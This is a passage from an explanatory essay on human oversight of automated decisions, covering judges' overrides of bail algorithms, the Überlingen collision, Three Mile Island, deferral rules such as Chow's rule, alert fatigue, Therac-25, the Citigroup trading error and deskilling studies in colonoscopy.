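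The less successful judges also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an address outside the state. They were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant accused of a serious violent crime while free before trial. That case was almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them, but it was hard to forget.

The researchers count only misconduct, so a judge with other aims could look unskilled. They found similar results when they separated missed court dates from new crimes and looked at different groups of defendants. They also cite a similar pattern outside the courts, in a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often departed from a hiring recommendation ended up with worse staff.

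Public pressure did not make judges' use of the algorithm more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct changed little. Judges may learn from an election which mistakes voters resent, but this does not help them recognise dangerous defendants.

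### Call workers and a faulty score

The algorithm used by a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes malfunctioned. Hotline staff decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016, software used the county's records to give each family a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one.

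A technical fault made some inputs wrongly appear as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores, so they could look among 11,802 reports for signs that the workers had recognised the wrong ones.

The evidence is mixed for cases where the score was too high. Workers declined to investigate 43 per cent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, although declining meant asking a supervisor. But they declined to investigate 34 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, so they were only somewhat better than chance at picking out the false labels.

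The hotline staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the staff had apparently noticed real signs of danger.

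De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still read the original records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. When an input to the score was wrongly set to zero, the workers could often still find the correct entry and use it.

These results are consistent with the bail study. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that worked as intended, while De-Arteaga and colleagues studied whether workers could compensate for one that malfunctioned. The hotline staff have not been shown to predict harm better than a correctly calculated score. Together, the studies suggest that people are better at noticing when an algorithm is using incorrect information than at improving its predictions when the information is correct.

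### One aircraft obeyed the machine and the other did not

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two planes died, many of them schoolchildren. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

According to the German investigators' 2004 report, 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller covering two workstations alone told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the plane's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The DHL crew followed their own TCAS instruction, which was also to descend.

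The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. They may have thought that he had a better view of the traffic, but he did not know that TCAS had issued instructions to either crew. The two TCAS units had coordinated those instructions with each other.

Here the value of an override depended on what the other crew did. The aircraft separate if both crews follow TCAS, which tells one to climb and the other to descend, or if both follow a controller who gives them opposite directions. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS 90 per cent of the time and the controller otherwise. They will follow different sources in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of encounters. If the controller's plan has an even chance of reversing the TCAS plan, both aircraft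 will go the same way in 9 per cent of encounters. Letting each crew choose can therefore be worse than requiring every crew to follow the same source, whether that is TCAS or the controller.

A similar override had nearly caused a collision 17 months earlier. In January 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines jumbo jet followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The jet narrowly missed another Japan Airlines aircraft, and the violent manoeuvre injured about a hundred people.

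At the time of the Überlingen accident, the rules contradicted each other on whether TCAS or the controller had priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. The only exception is when following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. This still allows for broken-leg cases, but a controller's contrary instruction no longer counts as one.

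### Turning down the cooling at Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back an automatic safety system that was working correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

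Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the pressure fell. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began pumping more water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, the operators shut off one pump and greatly reduced the flow from another. About half of the core eventually melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

The operators acted as they did because an instrument showed the water rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill up. They took the high level to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. In fact, steam was forming in the reactor's cooling system and pushing water into the tank while the total amount of water in the system fell.

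The automatic controls responded to the falling pressure, while the operators acted on extra information, the water level. But the water level was misleading while the valve was open, much like the out-of-state addresses that the less successful judges relied on. Extra information improves an override only if the person understands what it means in the present situation.

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on. It also found that operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

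Soon after the accident, American regulators told operators of such reactors not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe. Like the later rule for pilots, this one allows an override only for a specific and serious reason.

### How an organisation can tell good overrides from bad

The best reason for an override is relevant information that the overseer has and the machine has not used. A simple check is to have overseers write that information down. "The records show an earlier removal that the score counted as zero" is a good reason. "The defendant lives in another state" is open to question, but once judges have recorded it, a court can test how well it predicts misconduct.

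Overseers also need feedback, but they usually see only some of the bad actions they fail to block and almost none of the good ones they block by mistake. A judge may hear that somebody they released was arrested again, but never learns that somebody they detained would have caused no trouble. Such feedback will tend to make overseers more cautious, even if they were already blocking too much.

Most overseers also see too few cases to learn how good they are, just as one doctor sees too few heart sounds to notice that a machine is failing. In the bail study, the average judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 points from a base of about 16 per cent. To detect a difference of that size in one judge's record, with a threshold of two standard errors, a court would need roughly

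(2 × √(0.16 × 0.84) / 0.024)² ≈ 930

released defendants, even if it already knew the algorithm's rate exactly. A court that combined its judges' records could also find out which reasons for overriding the algorithm tend to be right.

The record has to include the machine's output, the person's decision, the reason and what happened next. Blocked actions need special care because nobody sees what they would have led to. A court can compare judges who receive similar cases, as the bail study did. Where a mistake does little harm, an organisation can let a random sample of the disputed actions go ahead and see how they turn out. Nobody should do that with a collision warning, so airlines and power plants have to learn from simulators and near misses.

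A court could then give more discretion to the judges whose overrides improve on the algorithm and require a second opinion from the others. It would have to repeat the comparison after each update, because a judge whose overrides improved on the old version may do worse than the new one. The record can also expose a fault in the software. In Allegheny County, comparing the scores with the results of the investigations could have given staff a reason to check for one.

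## How can a system call for a person only when it needs one?

An overseer who has to check every output soon runs short of time or attention. A designer can instead have the system decide the easy cases and defer the hard ones to a person. This works only if the system can identify the hard cases and if someone is free and willing to examine them properly when they arrive.

### Chow's rule

The simplest method weighs the cost of a possible error against the cost of asking. Suppose that a wrong report from fracture software costs 100, in any unit, and a radiologist's check costs 5. If the software is right with probability *q*, accepting its answer costs (1 − *q*) × 100 on average. Asking is cheaper when

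(1 − *q*) × 100 > 5, which means *q* < 1 − 5/100 = 0.95.

The software should therefore call the radiologist whenever its confidence is below 95 per cent. C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind, now called Chow's rule, in 1957 for machines that read printed characters.

The threshold depends on what an error costs. If a missed fracture costs 1,000 and a false alarm still costs 100, the software should need 99.5 per cent confidence to clear a patient but only 95 per cent to report a break. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* describes a cruder version of this idea for liver cancer. In the best of four simulated arrangements, radiologists rechecked images that the software had cleared, to avoid missing a cancer, and their workload still fell by 54.5 per cent. The paper also cites a breast-screening study by Lång and colleagues, in which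 AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3 per cent compared with having two radiologists read every mammogram, and the cancer detection rate was no lower.

Chow's rule depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the person's check always produces the right answer. The second is that the confidence score is accurate, so that 97 per cent of the answers scored at 97 per cent are right. If a mistake costs 100 and only 90 per cent are right, accepting these answers costs 10 each on average. A check would cost 5, but the rule never triggers one because the score puts the average cost of accepting an answer at only 3.

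### Learning which cases the person handles better

A radiologist also makes mistakes, and some scans are hard for everybody. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system with its human partner in mind, an approach they called learning to defer. The system estimates how likely it is to be right about a case, *m*, and how likely the person is, *h*. With the same costs as before, it should call when

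*h* − *m* > 0.05.

The invented cases below show how this changes the decision.

| Scan | Software right | Radiologist right | Chow's rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's wrist, clear image | 97% | 96% | Accept | Accept |
| Child's wrist | 80% | 98% | Call | Call |
| Blurred image | 70% | 72% | Call | Accept |

Calling about the blurred image would cost 5 and improve the chance of a right answer by only two percentage points. (Taking a new X-ray would probably be better than either choice, but neither rule includes it.)

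To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct one. Madras and colleagues train the system by counting the error of whichever would have decided each case, the software or the person, and adding a penalty for consulting the person. The software can then concentrate on cases that people find hard, since its errors elsewhere matter less. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer, alongside "fracture" and "no fracture". They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their training method leads to the best rule for choosing between the software and the person.

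Much of the research has used simulated experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) came closer to using real ones by taking labels that people had given to small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers sorted these labels into three groups, treated each group as an expert and added errors. One expert, for example, specialised in frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and another in cars, birds, cats and deer. The penalty for consulting an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, the same ratio as in the fracture example. A simpler system asked a randomly chosen expert whenever its confidence was below 0.5. Compared with that system, the learned rule chose experts who were substantially more accurate on the pictures it sent them. But random choice is easy to beat, and the strengths of colleagues in a radiology department seldom differ as neatly as those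 of these experts.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes CoDoC, a program that uses an existing diagnostic system's confidence score to decide whether to accept the system's answer or pass the image to a clinician. In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, it correctly cleared more healthy people than clinicians working without AI, and it needed fewer human readings.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds another option. The system can decide alone, call a clinician and offer guidance, or call a clinician and offer none. Withholding guidance would be useful in a case like the heart-sound experiment, where doctors answered better on their own than after seeing a failing machine's advice. The researchers believe they are the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images that people had annotated. If so, hospitals have little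 evidence yet on how well the method would work with their own staff.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about how the person can change as well. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may be less accurate than the system estimates. Once in use, the system also has fewer chances to correct that estimate, because it receives the radiologist's answers only for the cases it hands over. A hospital could solve this by sending the radiologist a small random sample of the other cases.

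### Confident and wrong

Deferral is least dependable under distribution shift, when people may be needed most. Fracture software with two possible answers divides 100 per cent between them, leaving nothing for the possibility that the image is unlike anything in its training data. If a child's growth plate looks like a break, the software may report a fracture with 98 per cent confidence, and under Chow's rule the case would not go to a radiologist. A learned rule can make the same mistake because its estimates of the software's and the radiologist's accuracy come from older cases.

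Suppose answers above the threshold were right 98 per cent of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data, but are right only 80 per cent of the time at a new one. The average cost of accepting an answer has risen from 2 to 20, which is four times the cost of a check, but the software may call the radiologist no more often than before.

Designers can add a detector that estimates how closely an input resembles the training data. Some detectors treat low confidence from the classifier as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Others use the internal measurements that the classifier extracts from each image, and flag an image if its measurements are far from those of the training images. A third kind learns how probable different images are and flags improbable ones.

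All three can miss inputs that a person would immediately find strange. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined detectors based on a classifier's confidence or internal measurements. In their example, a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may be very sure about a picture of an aeroplane if it contains a feature that distinguishes the two animals. The features the classifier learned need not include any that separate both animals from aeroplanes. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

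Detectors also raise false alarms, and when unfamiliar scans are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the pneumonia detector in routine screening. If only 10 of a hospital's 1,000 daily scans are unfamiliar, and a detector catches seven of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, about one alarm in eight is correct. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce needless calls but miss more of the unfamiliar scans.

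Before relying on the detector, the hospital can at least measure how often it misses unfamiliar scans by testing it on known examples, such as children's wrists or images from a different scanner. But even a perfect detector would not help when the inputs lack the decisive fact, as they did during the Sydney siege.

### The cost of calling too often

Chow's rule tolerates many needless calls. Just below the threshold, the software is right in about 95 of every 100 cases, so the radiologist will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. These calls are worth making only if the radiologist keeps looking carefully. If so many needless calls lead the radiologist to miss half of the errors, a check at this level prevents an average loss of

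0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5

and still costs 5. The threshold should then be 0.90, because a check is worthwhile only if the software has at least a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A designer who instead responds to missed errors by making the software call more often may make the radiologist's attention worse.

People who receive too many alerts tend to dismiss them without much thought, which is known as alert fatigue. Like automation bias, which leads people to accept a machine's answer too readily, alert fatigue leads them to stop examining the case.

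### Therac-25 and the "P" key

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, relied on software for safety functions that an earlier model had also performed with separate hardware. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, although only eleven machines were installed.

When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required a complete reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Some messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. *The Operator Interface*, a supplement to the article, adds that a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

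On 21 March 1986 a man arrived at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and switched on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P", as she normally did after a pause, and the same thing happened.

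The software had failed to register her correction properly. The patient had felt a thump and heat after the first attempt and was getting up from the treatment table when she pressed "P". She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly a hundred times the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

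The operator later testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Most of them did not involve patients' safety, and her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Her response was reasonable given what she knew. The machine had presented a lethal fault as a minor one. It showed a misleading dose reading and let her continue by pressing the same key she used after trivial faults. A technician for the manufacturer testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose was either too high or too low, which call for opposite responses.

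The previous July, in Hamilton, Ontario, another Therac-25 had stopped and shown that it had given no dose. *Accident Accounts* reports that the operator tried the treatment four more times. This could have seemed like persistence with an unreliable machine, since nothing on the screen showed that radiation was reaching the patient.

The older Therac-20 had the same software fault as the machine in Tyler, but it also had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses when new students edited the settings in unusual ways. This was a nuisance but injured nobody, because the protection did not depend on how an operator responded to a message.

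A call for help should at least tell the person what might be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* mentions a system by Strong and colleagues that passes uncertain diagnoses to a person, along with a written guide to the main reasons for and against. Such a guide could save time, but it could also anchor the doctor's judgement if the reasons are wrong.

### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

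Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found that doctors overrode 90 per cent of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which had not yet been peer reviewed, reviewed 44 studies and put the figure at 79.8 per cent.

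Doctors may override an alert because they know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or because they plan to monitor the patient. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that they are careless. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

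The effort needed to dismiss an alert may affect how people respond to it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital flagged in 2024. The hospital used three kinds of alert.

| Alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
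|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital did not assign these levels at random. It may have used reminders for doubtful problems and mandatory alerts for clear mistakes, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra effort. The kind of problem mattered too. Doctors dropped or changed about 68 per cent of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but fewer than 2 per cent of those where the software flagged the drug as wrong for the condition. Either doctors often ignored good advice about what a drug is for, or the software's rules about this were poor. The hospital could find out which by reviewing a sample of these alerts with pharmacists.

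Some warnings went to a pharmacist after the doctor had given a reason. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through, as happened in about a fifth of the 1,384 pharmacist reviews. By Baum and Laux's test, the pharmacist was on the loop rather than in it. A time limit keeps patients from waiting, but it also lets prescriptions go through unseen when the pharmacist is busy.

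### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading arm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. In this case software was checking a person's work, but its warnings failed for much the same reasons as in a hospital.

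Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the company a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling.

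The warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but it contained no figure because market data was missing. The trader had earlier checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. Because the same data was missing, the software had multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. These stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" even though this pop-up was short and contained the decisive number, so a shorter list of warnings might have helped but would not necessarily have stopped the order.

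The teams responsible for monitoring trading also missed the problem. One team was away on scheduled leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filtering can reduce alert fatigue, but here it hid most of the warnings about a real emergency. That team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

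The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the company added a $4 billion limit to the European system eleven days after the error. The desk was unlikely to place an order thousands of times too large on purpose, so a hard limit could stop this kind of mistake without anyone having to make a judgement. Warnings are more useful for orders that are unusual but might be correct.

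### When every system calls at once

Even well-chosen calls are useless if nobody is free to answer. Suppose that a company runs 300 driverless taxis, each of which asks a remote agent for help once an hour, and that each request takes 20 seconds. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Together they create

300 × 20 = 6,000 seconds

of work an hour, enough to keep fewer than two people busy. The company employs five agents, which seems generous. If the cars run into trouble independently of each other, the number of requests will vary from hour to hour but will rarely exceed 350, and five agents can answer 900.

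Now suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each of the 300 cars asks for help twelve times an hour. The five agents can handle only 900 of those 3,600 requests, so the queue grows by 2,700 an hour. The company would need 20 agents to keep up.

In practice, a car waiting for an answer may not send another request, so the queue cannot grow forever, but the waiting cars stand still. If each of the 300 taxis drives for five minutes between requests and the agents answer 900 requests an hour, each taxi will wait about 15 minutes for every five minutes of driving. At any moment, about 225 of them will be blocking the street. Waymo faced a version of this problem during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

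The yearly average understates the danger because such events are rare. If the power fails for four hours once a year, the average rises only from 300 requests an hour to about 301.5, and a manager who plans from that average would see no reason to hire more people. A larger fleet makes the workload more predictable if cars fail independently, because their failures partly even out. It does not help when they all fail for the same reason, since twice as many cars then make twice as many requests in the same hour.

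Distribution shift can cause the same sudden rush. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, a good detector may flag every scan that morning as unfamiliar, while a poor one may flag none. The better detector is safer only if the hospital has enough radiologists to read the flagged scans or can postpone the non-urgent ones.

Overload also changes the threshold in Chow's rule, because the penalty for a check is higher than 5 if it keeps another case waiting. If the penalty rises to 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the taxis should cross more junctions without calling a person. But lowering the threshold automatically would be risky, because the software's confidence may be least reliable in the conditions that caused the rush.

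The taxi company has safer options. If all the requests have one cause, staff can deal with it once for the whole fleet. The company can also keep extra agents on call, or take cars off the road as soon as requests begin to rise. Five agents can serve 75 cars that each send twelve requests an hour, so the other 225 should park somewhere safe before they add requests to the queue.

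## Can people still do the work once the system is off?

The fifth premise of the argument for a final human control is that people can do without the system once it is off. A taxi company can park its cars, and its passengers can take a bus. But a hospital that switches off its fracture software still has patients whose scans must be read. It needs enough people who can still read them unaided, and the records and equipment they work with.

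### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a task can make the human part of it harder. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, and this tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch the machine for rare faults, a job at which people's attention soon fades, and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches gets no practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost the necessary skill by the time the machine fails.

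Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot one way and then the other. When operators who are out of practice see the temperature swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the valve. They also need more skill than usual, because they normally take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time to prepare.

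Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Her argument rests on general facts about memory and skill, so how much it matters in a particular job depends on which skills fade and how fast.

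### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to move the controls, they mostly kept to their course, height and speed, although only two said they ever practised this. They did much worse at navigating without the computer. All had learned to follow a chart using radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven were miles off the point at which a pilot must break off the landing if the runway is not in sight. Three descended below the minimum height, and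 only one pilot finished without any such error. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | What happened | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their assigned height | 13 |
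| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The last fault resembles the one the crew of Air France 447 faced. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they had dealt with the problem, and one did so 13 times. Almost all of them noticed that something was wrong, so they would have passed a test that measured only that.

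Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were not on the flight about 20 per cent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they follow the flight closely while the computer does the work. The correlation can't establish this, since weaker pilots may be more distractible. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much automation weakened them. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues cite, is better evidence that disuse causes the decline. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their manual flying skills but became significantly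 worse at procedures.

### Colonoscopies on days without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Narrow AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the system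 was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. If the whole fall was due to the doctors, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

But the study had no comparison clinics that went without AI. In the same months, Poland also suspended its national screening programme, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period. The doctors may have hurried, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

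Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients would explain why both figures were low. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

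The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so it may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it less easily explains why they fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

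Even if the doctors did get worse, they had probably not forgotten how to do the work. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, had used the AI for only a few months, and still worked without it on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal that needs testing.

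### A trial that found no loss

In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a quicker but less well-tested measure than the adenoma rate.

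| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (in the same months) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement, but mostly because each doctor's share of the work changed. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so the others' results counted for more. Allowing for differences between the doctors removed almost all of this apparent improvement. These doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

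For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, a rise to about 31 per cent, or anything in between, so it does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. They had also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Some may have paid it little attention, in which case they would be unlikely to do worse without it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may wear off after the system has gone. If so, the Polish study resembles a short outage, when staff expect the system back tomorrow, while the Norwegian study resembles a permanent withdrawal. The risk to a hospital might therefore be greatest in the first days after the system is switched off.

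Two other studies are also reassuring, though weak. Okumura and colleagues, cited in the Norwegian paper, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI erodes skill, and none of them covers staff who have worked with it for a decade.

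### Enough people, and something to work with

Skilled staff can't replace a machine if there are too few of them. In breast screening, Lång and colleagues found a 44 per cent cut in readings, from 2,000 per 1,000 women to about 1,120. If a hospital lets its staff shrink to match and the software then goes down, it will be 880 readings short for every 1,000 women and would need nearly 80 per cent more radiologists to keep up. When the software returns, the remaining staff will have no spare time to clear the backlog.

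A hospital can free up staff quickly by dropping other work. When screening stopped, the Polish centres did many more diagnostic colonoscopies, but people due for screening went without it.

Staff also need equipment, data and instructions that do not depend on the system. The 747 pilots still had beacons and charts, so they lacked only practice. The first officer on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a wheel for moving the tail by hand but could not turn it against the air pressure. Bainbridge recommended showing a plant's most important readings on directly wired displays, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. In Allegheny County, hotline staff could still open the original records when the risk score was wrong. If staff can open the records only through the faulty program, they lose access when it is switched off. Instructions for working by hand should be on paper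 for the same reason.

Users may have no say in when a system is switched off. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. These were general-purpose models, and the public one had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. A hospital that lost its scan-reading software for nearly three weeks, after using it for five years, would struggle much more.

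### Why a faulty system stays on

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people gave up a model after seeing a few mistakes, and switching cost them nothing. An organisation has to pay to switch, so it may make the opposite mistake and keep a faulty system running. Perez examined 1,213 incidents in which AI did harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. That figure relies on coding by two language models, and the true share is probably lower because a collection of harms tends to leave out systems that somebody stopped in time, but many systems evidently kept running after they had hurt somebody.

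Sometimes nobody knows how badly the system performs. Sánchez cites a sepsis detection model that was already in clinical use when it scored 0.63 in an outside evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Managers may also keep a system they know to be faulty because they have spent so much on it. That is a poor reason, since the money is gone whether the system runs or not. The loss of trained staff is a better one. Suppose an insurer's software makes 60 errors in every 1,000 claims, each costing £500 to put right. The staff used to make 30 errors when they worked by hand, which costs £9,000 more per 1,000 claims in wages. Going back to manual work would save

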